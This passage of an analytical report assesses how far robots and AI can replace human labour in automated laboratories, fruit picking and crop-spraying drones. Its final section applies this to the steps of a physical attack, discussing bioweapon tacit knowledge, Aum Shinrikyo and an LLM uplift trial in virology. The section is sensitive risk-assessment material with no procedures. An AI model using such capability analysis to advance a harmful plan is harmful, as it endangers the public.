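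A rough calculation still shows why the project was worthwhile. If preparing and loading ten plates takes one person an eight-hour day, each of the 3,120 reactions on them takes about nine seconds of human time, far less than mixing one by hand. Smith and colleagues write that supplies cost more than staff in laboratories like this. But by the same calculation, the machines would run out of plates within days if nobody came in.

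OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people had to handle the reagents and improve the procedure, and that practical laboratory details still need experienced operators. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the programs that control the instruments, leaving GPT-5 to choose only which ingredients went into each well.

### Closed loops in materials and biology

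The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California shows how a closed loop can go wrong even when its robots work. It makes inorganic powders by mixing and heating ingredients. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes how it combines robotics with databases, recipes that software extracted from published papers, and machine learning to interpret the results. When a recipe fails, the software uses calculated reaction energies to propose another route. In 2023 its developers reported in Nature that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets.

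Chemists including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton disputed this, arguing that the automatic analysis of X-ray measurements was unreliable and that the laboratory had made no new materials. They thought many of the powders were known compounds in which different elements share positions in the crystal, a possibility the predictions had ignored. Their objection was to how the powders were identified, not to the robots' ability to make them. Misidentifying a powder matters more in a closed loop than in a single experiment, because the software uses each conclusion to choose what to make next.

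Automated laboratories run fastest when the robot doesn't have to pick anything up. PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, makes light-emitting crystals inside droplets that are pumped through tubes, so it needs no hands. It completed 120 experiments in 12 hours, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report. Scientists chose the starting materials and the property to improve, and the software then varied the proportions, temperature and reaction time. However, PoLARIS can only do chemistry that works in a flowing droplet, and a 12-hour run is too short to test how much maintenance it needs.

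AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in Nature in November 2026, covers more kinds of work. A person types a request, AI agents design and run a DNA experiment on more than 20 types of equipment, and robot arms move the samples. One project can involve thousands of operations. People step in only to restock reagents and service the hardware, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026).

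In its developers' tests, the system matched the yields of an expert-tuned method for making DNA, ran several procedures at once 3.2 times faster, and identified a known cancer mutation. It also stored digital data in DNA and recovered it exactly. The last test is the most convincing evidence of reliability because a serious mistake at any stage would have corrupted the data, although storage schemes usually correct some errors.

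*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025), an early version of the paper, explains that the developers designed the AI, the experiments and the instruments together. The system tracks the state of each instrument and adapts its procedures to it. In most other automated laboratories, scientists have to configure the instruments themselves. AutoDNA removes much of that work, but "just two chores" understates what remains. Restocking and servicing cover supply and maintenance for the whole laboratory, and could take anywhere from an hour a month to several hours a day.

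Arranging the parts can also make delicate work much easier. A robot at MIT built a working laser cavity, in which light bounces between precisely aligned mirrors, from parts scattered on a table. *Naukowiec może iść do domu. To laboratorium samo zrobi eksperymenty* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that the build took 50 operations and 30 minutes. When researchers deliberately knocked parts out of place, the robot detected the change and realigned them.

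Each mirror and lens sat in a holder with a printed code on top and a magnetic base. Small wireless devices, rather than the robot's gripper, turned the adjustment knobs. The 30 minutes don't include the time spent making and fitting the holders, though that work is well worth doing for parts that a laboratory uses every week.

### Robots that use the bench as people do

A more general robot would use ordinary laboratory equipment without special holders or tracks. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Self-Building Labs*, where they gave OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, control of the instruments and robot arms in a University of Toronto laboratory. The system uses photographs and device documentation to build a simulated copy of the laboratory, works out which skills it lacks, and develops them in the simulation and then on the real robot.

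In the main test, the system prepared and monitored a plate of tiny light-emitting crystals called quantum dots. It sent 236 commands to a liquid handler, and an arm on a rail then took the plate through 19 stages of transfer, sealing and loading. An instrument measured the wells over eight hours. People prepared the stock solutions, pipetted them into a source plate, supplied the initial information and approved the plan. The experiment used only one plate, so the system didn't use the results to design a second one.

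Another of its tasks was to load a plate into a chromatography instrument, which separates a mixture into its components. The instrument was designed for human hands. The robot had to release a spring-loaded lock, pull out a drawer, work out how far it had opened and lower the plate into a holder with less than a millimetre to spare. The whole procedure has 32 actions. Bai and colleagues found that the arm could make such tight insertions only once it could sense force and torque, which supports Brooks's case for touch, at least for this kind of work.

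The language model was too slow to guide the arm in normal use, so once it had found a sequence that worked, it wrote a program for it, with sensor checks and ways to recover from common problems. The model took over again only when something unexpected happened. The result resembles an ordinary scripted robot, but having an AI system write the script could save a great deal of specialist labour. Bai and colleagues describe workflows that the robot completed but do not report success rates, and they write that the next step is to measure any reduction in engineering effort.

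The system also needed human help. People settled disagreements between AI agents that had got stuck in repeated exchanges, and helped the system find the right needle depth, which the cameras couldn't judge. Some instruments failed without reporting an error. If a machine reports that it has sealed a plate when it hasn't, the software carries on and the samples dry out. A person holding the plate would notice at once. The paper's more ambitious scenes, in which robots move racks between workstations and carry samples between floors, were only simulated.

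Vision-language-action models (VLAs) have much lower success rates on laboratory tasks than fixed automation. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a model trained for this work that averaged 71.1% success on a benchmark of tasks such as pressing a button, opening an equipment door and pouring a liquid, and 70.0% on variations outside its training. In the familiar setting, it pressed the button every time but picked up labware only 49.2% of the time. Pouring was harder still for this model and the others tested.

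Scores from other laboratory studies may include partial credit or human help. *MambaAct* (2026) gives half a point when a robot grasps a test tube but fails to put it in the holder. *VLA-Precision* (2026) trains robots to attach pipette tips, transfer liquid and load tube racks while a person corrects them. It tracks the share of attempts that the robot finishes alone. It also tracks an "effective" rate, which includes attempts finished with help and subtracts the share of movements that a person corrected. If the robot finished every attempt but a person corrected a tenth of the movements in each, its effective rate would be 90% and its unaided rate zero.

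Companies' demonstrations tend to look better. In May, the robotics start-up Genesis AI (2026) released a video of its robot hands pipetting and transferring liquids, and claimed "human-level" manipulation. The company also says the hands work reliably but, like Figure with its dishwasher demonstration, does not report the number of attempts or the success rate.

Some laboratory humanoids are entirely controlled by people. In November 2026, TASS's *Russian, Chinese scientists develop humanoid robot to handle hazardous reagents* described a machine in Shenzhen that handles test tubes by copying an operator's gestures through a camera. The machine is useful because it keeps people away from acids. An engineer on the project also said that it frees employees' hands, but the operator's hands are still occupied while the robot copies them.

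### How soon could a laboratory run unattended?

Smith and colleagues expect autonomous laboratories to replace more and more traditional laboratory work within a few years. Shetty, one of the paper's senior authors, told Buntz that some work will still be done at the bench because automating it doesn't make sense. Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer at North Carolina State University, called AutoDNA remarkable and expects science to involve many autonomous laboratories. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, however, concludes that the chemistry systems it reviews "do not establish an unattended general scientist".

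Much of this disagreement is about how long a laboratory must run without people to count as "unattended", and what kind of work it must be doing. Shetty already has robots run her experiments overnight. A laboratory that repeats one kind of plate experiment could probably run through a weekend if it had enough supplies. None of the studies here shows a laboratory with varied work running for months without anyone going in.

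Preparing samples is one obstacle to automation. Machines can do almost anything with a clear liquid in a standard plate, but samples also arrive as soil, tissue, sticky powders or frozen blocks, and a person has to turn these into something a machine can dispense. Even in Ginkgo's project, where every ingredient came from the laboratory's own stock, solids in a few solutions spoiled the early data.

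Older laboratory instruments are hard to automate because many have doors, drawers and knobs but no way for software to operate them or check their condition. A laboratory can replace them, which is expensive, or use a robot that operates them as a person would. Bai and colleagues show that using a robot is feasible for one difficult instrument. They also note that adapting a laboratory often depends on practical knowledge that specialists find hard to pass on.

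Automation also takes time to set up, which is hard to recover on a procedure that few people need. If automating a procedure takes 40 hours of engineering and saves half an hour of bench work per run, the laboratory breaks even after 80 runs. A drug company that screens compounds every day soon reaches that number, but a lot of research is more like that of a doctoral student who plans to do an experiment six times. Cloud laboratories help by sharing the setup among customers, as long as enough of them want similar procedures. AI systems that write the control programs could help more. The Toronto system took about 90 minutes to model an existing chemistry platform, though it needed human guidance to use the platform.

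Larger laboratories need repairs more often. Suppose each instrument runs for an average of 1,000 hours before it breaks down and needs a person to fix it, and that breakdowns are independent. A laboratory with ten instruments has about a 55% chance of having no breakdowns over a 60-hour weekend (e^−0.6). With 100 instruments, the chance is about 0.25% (e^−6). Spare instruments would let most of the work continue, but someone would still have several instruments to repair on Monday.

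People can give some of the help that automated laboratories need remotely. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories that run around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. Someone at home can fix a stalled program or reschedule a plate, but someone has to be in the laboratory to fix a leaking tube or replace an empty bottle.

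More laboratories of this kind are planned. In August, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced projects at Caltech, MIT, the University of Maryland and Northwestern University. The US Department of Energy is also paying Ginkgo to build a laboratory with 97 robots in Washington State, due to open by 2030. If its operators published a log of every time a person had to go in, and why, that would be better evidence of how much work still needs people than another record number of experiments.

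## Farm robots and spraying drones

Farm machines work in mud, wind and changing light, among plants that grow and move. A tractor or sprayer can stray a few centimetres from its line and still do its job, but a robot that picks apples has to find fruit that is often hidden behind leaves and grip it without bruising it. So machines that drive and spray already cover millions of hectares, while robots that pick fruit are only starting to move beyond trials.

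### Tractors, sprayers and weeders

Satellite guidance can keep a tractor within a few centimetres of a planned line, which relieves the driver of tedious steering. Removing the driver altogether is harder, because somebody has to notice a ditch, an animal or a clogged implement, as well as hitch up the equipment and refuel.

The US manufacturer John Deere sells a system called See & Spray that also chooses where to spray. Cameras along the boom, the arm that holds the nozzles, find the weeds, and the sprayer treats only those spots. Customers used it on more than 1 million acres (about 400,000 hectares) in 2024 and saved an average of 59% of their herbicide, according to John Deere's *See & Spray Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024). In 2025 the area passed 5 million acres and the average saving was nearly 50%, as Robotics and Automation News reported from the company's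 figures. The savings work out at about 8 gallons of herbicide mix per acre in 2024 and 6 in 2025, a season Deere describes as rainy and weedy. A weedy year should lower the savings, since the system saves nothing where weeds cover the ground.

All these numbers come from Deere, but the company promises that farmers pay the fee, $5 an acre in a growing crop or $1 on fallow land, only if See & Spray saves them money (John Deere, 2025). In August 2026 a Deere executive put the savings above 50% and said that about a third of the North American sprayers on order included the system, according to Farm Equipment. See & Spray saves far more herbicide than labour, though. The driver stops to refill less often, but the machine still needs a driver and someone to mix the herbicide.

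Some weeding robots use no herbicide. The US company Carbon Robotics makes a machine that a tractor pulls across vegetable beds while cameras find the weeds and lasers burn them. The lasers have to be aimed much more precisely than a sprayer, but the machine doesn't have to grip stems or pull up roots. In China, laser weeders are just beginning to reach farms, according to Global Times' *China's agricultural drone fleet exceeds 300,000 units, ranking first in the world* (2026).

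Mowing between trees is another job that needs no delicate contact. The Chinese company XAG, best known for its spraying drones, has a robotic mower that runs for up to 40 minutes on a charge at up to 1.5 metres a second, according to Newsgd. At that speed, it could mow at most 3.6 km of orchard row per charge.

### Reaching a fruit and picking it

Picking a fruit can be much harder for a robot than reaching it. *HarvestPoint-ACT* (August 2026) compared five control policies in a laboratory, using a mock-up of a tree canopy with artificial fruit. Four standard policies brought the gripper to the right fruit in 76 to 84% of attempts but never picked any. The fifth, which the researchers designed for the task, works with a specific target fruit and a point at which to harvest it. It picked 88%, taking 21.5 seconds for each success. The test used only four arrangements of fruit, and it couldn't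 measure bruising because the fruit was artificial.

*A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a trailer-mounted robot that picks apples in orchards with two arms, one above the other. A camera locates the apples, and software assigns the higher ones to the upper arm and the lower ones to the lower arm. Each arm ends in a soft silicone suction cup. Once the cup has sealed against an apple, the arm twists to break the stem, and pressure sensors show whether the cup still holds the fruit.

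This design avoids much of the contact problem. The cup can grip an apple even when it lands 1.5 cm off centre, and the robot doesn't need to know the apple's shape or which way it faces. Each arm needs only four degrees of freedom, one of which is used only for twisting.

In October 2025 the robot made 1,738 picking attempts in two commercial orchards in Washington State, and 80.0% succeeded. Each arm took an average of 7.53 seconds per attempt, so with both arms working continuously the robot would pick an apple about every 4.7 seconds. Most failures involved leaves that hid the apple or blocked the suction cup, weak suction, or branches that knocked the fruit away. Zhu and colleagues tested about 250 trees but evaluated only 195 positions, leaving out the rest because they were still calibrating or tuning the robot. That is reasonable for measuring a finished design, but a grower's results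 would also include the positions where the robot worked poorly.

The 80% success rate is a share of the apples that the robot tried to pick, not of the whole crop, so it leaves out any apples that the robot didn't see or judged out of reach. The previous year, the same group's robot picked 80.7% and 79.7% of the apples it attempted in two orchards, according to *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025). Those figures include apples that took two or more attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with the newer robot's 80%. With one retry per apple, the newer robot could reach up to 96%, though probably less, because a branch that blocks the first attempt will still be there for the second.

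These robots have improved, but slowly. An early single-arm robot from the same group succeeded 52.1% of the time. A kiwifruit harvester picked 56% in 2018 against a goal of 80%, and *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports similar results for the two seasons before 2018. The harvester's hand sometimes hit neighbouring fruit or closed without fully enclosing its target.

The apple robot also damages more fruit than people do. In a separate test in Michigan, 91.2% of the apples it picked kept the top US grade, compared with 98.0% of apples that people picked and sent through the same conveyors. The difference came from one variety, Pink Lady. A batch of another variety, Nicoter, spent a month in cold storage before inspection.

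| Damage after a month in storage | Robot | Picked by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Bruises | 2.4–4.9% | 1.3% |
| Punctures | 11.8–19.1% | 6.5% |
| Missing stems | About 34% | Not measured |

The paper's abstract gives the bruise rate but leaves out the puncture and stem results, which look worse. Some of the punctures probably come from the conveyors, since 10.4% of hand-picked apples that went through them also had punctures. The robot did less damage at its faster setting, but this may be chance, since there were only three batches at each speed.

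Growers have good reason to want such a machine, because labour makes up about 28% of the cost of producing premium apples in Washington. But the current robot may not reduce that labour. A tractor has to pull it to each tree, and an operator has to line it up. The robot made about nine attempts per stop, which would take 34 seconds with two arms working continuously. If moving and aligning it takes another 30 seconds, and a driver and an operator stay with it throughout, each apple picked takes about 18 seconds of human time, probably more than picking it by hand. A trailer that moved and aligned itself would help more than a faster arm.

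### How many drones spray crops

A spraying drone follows a planned route over the field and never has to touch the crop. The largest maker is DJI, a Chinese company. Its farming arm, DJI Agriculture (2026), reports that more than 600,000 of its drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2025, and DroneXL (2026) reports that the fleet grew by half in a year. DJI also counts more than 600,000 trained operators, so there is still about one trained person for every drone.

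The figures for area are harder to interpret. China's 300,000 or more farm drones cover 30.67 million hectares of farmland a year, according to Global Times. But Global Times' *Drones widely used on northeast China's black soil farmlands* (2026) says DJI's drones covered nearly 40 million hectares last year in Heilongjiang province alone. The figure for the whole country in 2024 was 173 million hectares, according to a white paper by DJI and the newspaper Farmers' Daily, summarised in FreshPlaza's *China reports global growth in agricultural drone use*.

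One province can't have sprayed more land than its whole country, so the reports must use different measures of area. Most likely, the smallest figure includes each field once, and the larger ones include it again every time a drone sows, fertilises or sprays it. In that case, the average field gets five or six passes a year.

Drones are less common on American farms. In 2023, 12% of large family farms used them, compared with 9% of midsize and 2% of small ones, according to Cordero's *Trump drone tariffs target a technology still used unevenly across US farms* (2026).

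### Who does the work on a spraying day

The flight may be automatic, but people do most of the work around it. They plan the route, check the weather and bring the drone, batteries, water and pesticide to the field. While the pilot watches the drone, a helper mixes the next load, then refills the tank and changes the battery when the drone lands. At the end of the day they clean the equipment, and eventually a technician has to repair it.

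In July 2026 XAG launched drones that recharge and refill at a ground station without human help, so one pilot can run several at once, according to Caixin's *XAG Unveils Farming Drones That Don't Always Need Piloting* (2026). The station also mixes the liquid from preset recipes, washes the equipment and plans the routes. The table compares this system with an ordinary drone.

| Job | Ordinary drone | Drone with an automatic station |
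|---|---|---|
| Planning | Pilot, with software | Software, though a person should check the result |
| Transport | Crew | Crew, with the station to move or install as well |
| Mixing and filling | Helper | Station |
| Battery changes | Helper | Station recharges the drone |
| Watching the flight | One pilot per drone | One pilot for several drones, where the law allows it |
| Cleaning | Crew | Station, once someone starts the cycle |
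| Repair | Technician | Technician, with more machinery to look after |

Claims about how much labour drones save usually omit the size of the crew. Lin Zhengping, a pest-management researcher at a government station in Heilongjiang, told Xinhua that drones work more than 20 times as fast as manual spraying. If two people run the drone instead of one, the gain per worker is half as large.

Wang Zhenguo, a rice grower in the same report, took just over two days to fertilise 40 hectares, or about 20 hectares a day. Suppose a pilot and a helper each work ten hours a day, with two hours on planning, transport and upkeep and eight on flying and refilling. The next table shows the effect of replacing the helper with a station during the flying hours, and of having one pilot look after three drones instead of one. It keeps planning, transport and upkeep at four worker-hours per drone.

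| Arrangement | Worker-hours per drone per day | Hectares per worker-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, one drone | 20 | 1.0 |
| Station, one pilot per drone | 12 | 1.7 |
| Station, one pilot for three drones | 6.7 | 3.0 |

The last arrangement cuts the labour of flying and refilling to a sixth, but total labour only to a third, because planning, transport and upkeep take as much work as before. Even if one pilot could watch an unlimited number of drones, the crew would cover no more than 5 hectares per worker-hour. The real limit could be lower, since the stations also need transport and repair.

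By Lin's ratio, a person with a backpack sprayer would cover about 1 hectare in the same ten-hour day, or 0.1 hectares per worker-hour. A tractor is faster than both on open ground. With a 30-metre boom at 15 km/h, it covers 45 hectares an hour, and even if the driver spends half the day refilling, turning and travelling, it averages more than 20 hectares per worker-hour. These are rough estimates, but the gaps are wide enough that field measurements are unlikely to change the order.

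Drones are most useful where tractors can't go. Tall corn leaves little room for a tractor late in the season, and rice farmers used to carry heavy spray tanks through the mud. Zhou Li, an agricultural economist at Renmin University, says drones also suit hillsides and small, scattered plots. A cooperative growing water bamboo in Zhejiang province can treat about 33 hectares in a day with drones, and saves 5,000 to 6,000 yuan ($750 to $900) each time it sprays.

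The white paper's job figures provide a rough check on the estimate. It attributes nearly 500,000 jobs in China to farm drones, which works out to about 350 hectares per job each year. At 1 hectare per worker-hour, that is 35 ten-hour days, which is plausible for seasonal work.

Much of this work is moving from hired crews to farmers. In China, farmers made up about 10% of farm-drone owners in 2016, and they now make up 60% of DJI's farm customers. Justin Gong, a senior vice president at XAG, says hired pilots earn more by finishing quickly and tend to avoid remote farms, according to Dagens PS's *Kinesiska XAG*, a Swedish report on his interview with the Financial Times. He wants every farmer to have a robot, and thinks China needs 3 million drones over the next three years as people leave the countryside. That is about ten times the current fleet, and XAG is preparing to list its shares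 in Hong Kong, so the forecast warrants some caution.

### Rules on pilots, pesticides and imports

The law, as well as the machine, determines whether one person can run several drones. In the United States, commercial operators need certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the pilot and for agricultural flying, and states license people who apply pesticides. The FAA's basic rules for drones under 55 lb (25 kg) require a pilot to get a waiver before flying more than one at a time. Heavier drones, including many large sprayers, fly under exemptions with separate conditions.

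The US also restricts drones based on where they are made. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment for sale, added foreign-made drones to its list of security risks. The University of California guide *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Adds Foreign-Made Drones and Key Parts* explains that new foreign models generally can't get authorisation, but the restriction doesn't stop farmers from flying drones they already own. Importers could also keep selling models that were already authorised.

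Two proposals from July 2026 would close much of that gap. One would stop imports and sales of previously authorised equipment from nine companies, including XAG, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). The other covers foreign drones in categories that the FCC (2026) calls "military-grade". These include drones that can spray pesticides, swarming drones, docking stations and any drone of 55 lb or more, so the proposal could block most of what one pilot needs to run several sprayers. Farmers could still fly drones they had already bought, but DJI says repairing them would become very hard, according to PetaPixel's *There Are 3,824 Comments on the FCC's Latest Drone Ban* (2026). A company that trains drone pilots counted 98.6% of the 3,824 comments as opposing the rule.

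Both measures were still proposals in early October, according to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*. The comment period on "military-grade" drones had closed by then, and separate limits on components from listed companies were due to take effect on October 13, as Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026) reports.

Since September 3, importers have had to pay an additional 100% tariff on docking stations and on drones over 25 kg, although some agricultural parts are exempt. Higgins (2026), in *Tariffs put new pressure on agricultural drone industry*, interviewed Kenton Richter, who sprays crops in southern Ohio and recently bought two DJI drones. Richter says comparable American machines can cost nearly twice as much, a gap the tariff could largely remove. But he also prefers DJI for its signal, its reliability and its supply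 of parts and dealers, and the tariff won't give American manufacturers those advantages. A farmer who can't afford an imported docking station will still need a helper to refill the drone.

China makes it easier to become a farm drone operator. Its national drone regulations, in force since January 2024, let people fly ordinary farm drones without the usual pilot's licence if they pass the manufacturer's training. DJI has trained 45,000 operators in Heilongjiang, where 33,000 of its drones were in use last year.

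The European Union is much stricter. It bans spraying pesticides from the air, and member states can grant individual exceptions only with a good deal of paperwork, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council agrees position to simplify and strengthen food and feed safety requirements*. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed letting countries exempt whole types of drone, as long as the pesticide is explicitly authorised for drone use, according to a Council of the EU document. National governments backed the exemption in May 2026 and want to be able to allow drones before the Commission has listed the approved types. The Council of the EU says the governments' text would also let countries accept advance notice for low-risk products instead of an approved spraying plan.

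The European Parliament has put off its vote on the wider pesticide package until 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026). The ban doesn't cover sowing or fertilising, and a Swedish company already has permission to use a large DJI drone mainly for those jobs.

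## Which steps of a harmful plan still need human hands

A spraying drone flies by itself, but people plan its route, bring it to the field and repair it. A physical attack also involves several kinds of work: obtaining materials, preparing them, assembling the parts, transporting the result, putting it in place and dealing with whatever goes wrong. Researchers can't test robots on such a plan, but most of this work resembles lawful work that robots have already tried. The verdicts below are based on how robots did at that lawful work.

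| Kind of work | Can machines do it in late 2026? | Evidence from lawful work |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining materials | Only with staff | Warehouse arms handle more than 99% of items, but people still restock even AutoDNA's highly automated laboratory |
| Skilled preparation | Only with staff, and only for procedures that someone has already automated | In OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein project, 27 of the 52 authors prepared materials or loaded and unloaded machines |
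| Assembly | Not for a one-off job | Furniture assembly is at the early research stage, and ten openly available policies never managed to plug in RoboDojo's charger |
| Transport | Yes, along a prepared route, but people load the machine | An employee has to move Boston Dynamics' Stretch into place before it can unload a container |
| Placement | Only with staff in unfamiliar places | Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 74.2% of general pick-and-place trials with grippers |
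| Coping with failure | Only when engineers foresaw the failure | The Toronto laboratory's instruments sometimes failed without reporting an error |

Whether a robot saves labour on assembly depends on how often the task is repeated. Weeks of tuning are worthwhile on a production line, but an attack may happen only once. In the labour formula for factories, each task's share of the setup time is S/N, where S is the total setup time and N is the number of times the task is done. For a single attack N is 1, so the full setup time counts towards one task. If a robot needs 40 hours of preparation for a job that takes a person two hours, using the robot adds at least 38 hours of work.

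However, someone planning harm may care more about keeping the plan secret than about saving time. A lone planner might spend 40 hours setting up a robot to avoid asking someone else for two hours of help. Robots could therefore weaken the check that other people provide long before they save any labour, as long as the planner knows how to set one up.

Judging robots by commercial standards may also understate how useful they would be to a reckless person. A factory won't accept a machine that fails one time in ten or might injure a worker. Someone who doesn't care about safety could tolerate more failures, though these might injure them or attract attention.

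A plan fails if any essential part of it fails. If five of the six kinds of work each succeed 90% of the time and the sixth succeeds 10% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 6% of the time (0.9⁵ × 0.1). Raising the five easier parts to 99% increases this only to about 9.5%, while raising the hardest part to 50% increases it to about 30%. A new tool therefore matters most if it helps with the hardest part.

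### Skill that nobody writes down

Many specialists in biological weapons think the hardest part of making them is the skilled work. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how scientists work, explains why in the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* (2014). Scientists publish explicit knowledge in articles and textbooks, but they learn tacit knowledge by working in a laboratory with other people, and much of it is never written down.

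Vogel criticises a US advisory board that had to decide whether two contested virus studies were safe to publish. Its members read the manuscripts and spoke to the two lead scientists but never visited the laboratories or held in-depth interviews with the teams who did the experiments. They could therefore judge what the papers revealed, but not whether anyone else could repeat the work.

Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013) describes a well-known virology experiment that succeeded only after the researchers learned to recognise by eye and feel when an ingredient was ready. People without that skill failed to repeat the experiment, even with the written instructions and free access to the materials. Another project in the same field took ten researchers and three outside companies several years.

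Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, extends the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where one institute designed biological weapons and other sites had to produce them. A plant in Kazakhstan received detailed instructions and samples but took five years to succeed. Its staff couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work with them, and adapting the process to local conditions then took three more years of testing.

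She describes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to individuals, who may not know which of their habits make an experiment work. Some belongs to a team, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. Some is part of an organisation's working culture, and no single person has all of it. This last kind is especially hard to build up in secret programmes because the need to hide gets in the way of learning.

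On this view, an AI system's instructions only add explicit knowledge. A beginner can't tell when the instructions are wrong, and even correct ones don't build manual skill or adapt a method to a different room. Experts can make better use of the advice, but they still have to test it at the bench. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also complains that most assessments of new technology ignore every stage after design.

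Her argument is strong against the idea that instructions are enough, but it is a weaker guide to the future because her main cases are large state programmes from before modern AI. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's summary of her 2014 book, qualifies its main claim with "given current technology".

Robot learning could also get around part of the barrier. A policy trained on demonstrations can copy movements that the demonstrator can't put into words, and a company can load it onto any number of machines. But a skilled person still has to give the demonstrations, and policies often copy delicate work badly, as they did in RoboDojo. The recordings capture one person's movements, so they also leave out what a team knows collectively.

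### What Aum Shinrikyo had and still lacked

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, shows how far one private group got with money and many members. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reports a multi-year study of the cult's chemical and biological weapons programmes, based partly on interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on the study, which he worked on in its early stages. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled about two dozen properties there. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied for a doctorate in a related field, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

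The cult's biological programme appears to have harmed no one, despite repeated attempts between 1990 and 1993. One member fell into a vat of what the cult believed was poison and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness afterwards. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that this kind of work needs a "hands-on feel". Bleek also stresses that the cult lacked tacit knowledge, but thinks its bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the work.

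The cult did succeed with a chemical weapon. Its attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Aum is therefore evidence that a rich and determined group can fail at skilled physical work, but can also sometimes succeed.

More workers would probably not have helped Aum much. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, and CNAS reports that leaders drove the trucks. Leaders also exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara. Robots could have replaced some drivers and labourers, but Aum's worst shortages were of expertise and honest reporting.

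Aum's need for physical sites and people also exposed it to the police. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. Aum feared a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Danzig called the police's pursuit "remarkably lax", but it still made the cult shelve its programmes several times.

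Interruptions like these matter because the cult kept trying. Suppose each attempt has a 6% chance of success. A group that can try forever will eventually succeed, even if it learns nothing. If each failure also carries a 20% chance that the police stop the group for good, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 24%. If the chance of being stopped is 50%, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 11%. A group that learns from its failures would do better, and Bleek warns that failed attacks may be a sign that more successful ones will follow.

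He also warns against generalising from such an odd case. He knows of only one other attempt by a non-state group or individual to make and spread weapons of this kind, so the record can't show what a more competent group would achieve.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, offers more direct evidence on whether AI advice can replace practice. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. From June to August 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but no teaching beyond safety training and an introduction to language models.

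The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with language models blocked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
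|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters, or they might have more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

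After seeing the outcome, the researchers chose a statistical model to pool the results from all five tasks. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals end at the same number by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit and fairly good evidence against a very large one, but it is weaker than a result on the measure they had fixed in advance.

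People with language models also got further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days earlier. Beginners who get further might finish with more time, but an eight-week trial can't show whether they would.

Several findings support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and people who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because watching someone work conveys things that text can't. The model users also came to trust the models somewhat less over the weeks.

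Other findings count against a strong version of her view. Nine beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. Experts had thought growing cells would be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but it proved easier than expected, even without AI. An ordinary student with a good laboratory and time to practise can learn at least some of this skill.

Participants had a great advantage in the laboratory, because Hong and colleagues provided the rooms, equipment and supplies and simplified some of the work. Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. The trial therefore measures part of skilled preparation and leaves out most of the other work in the table, including obtaining materials and setting up a workspace.

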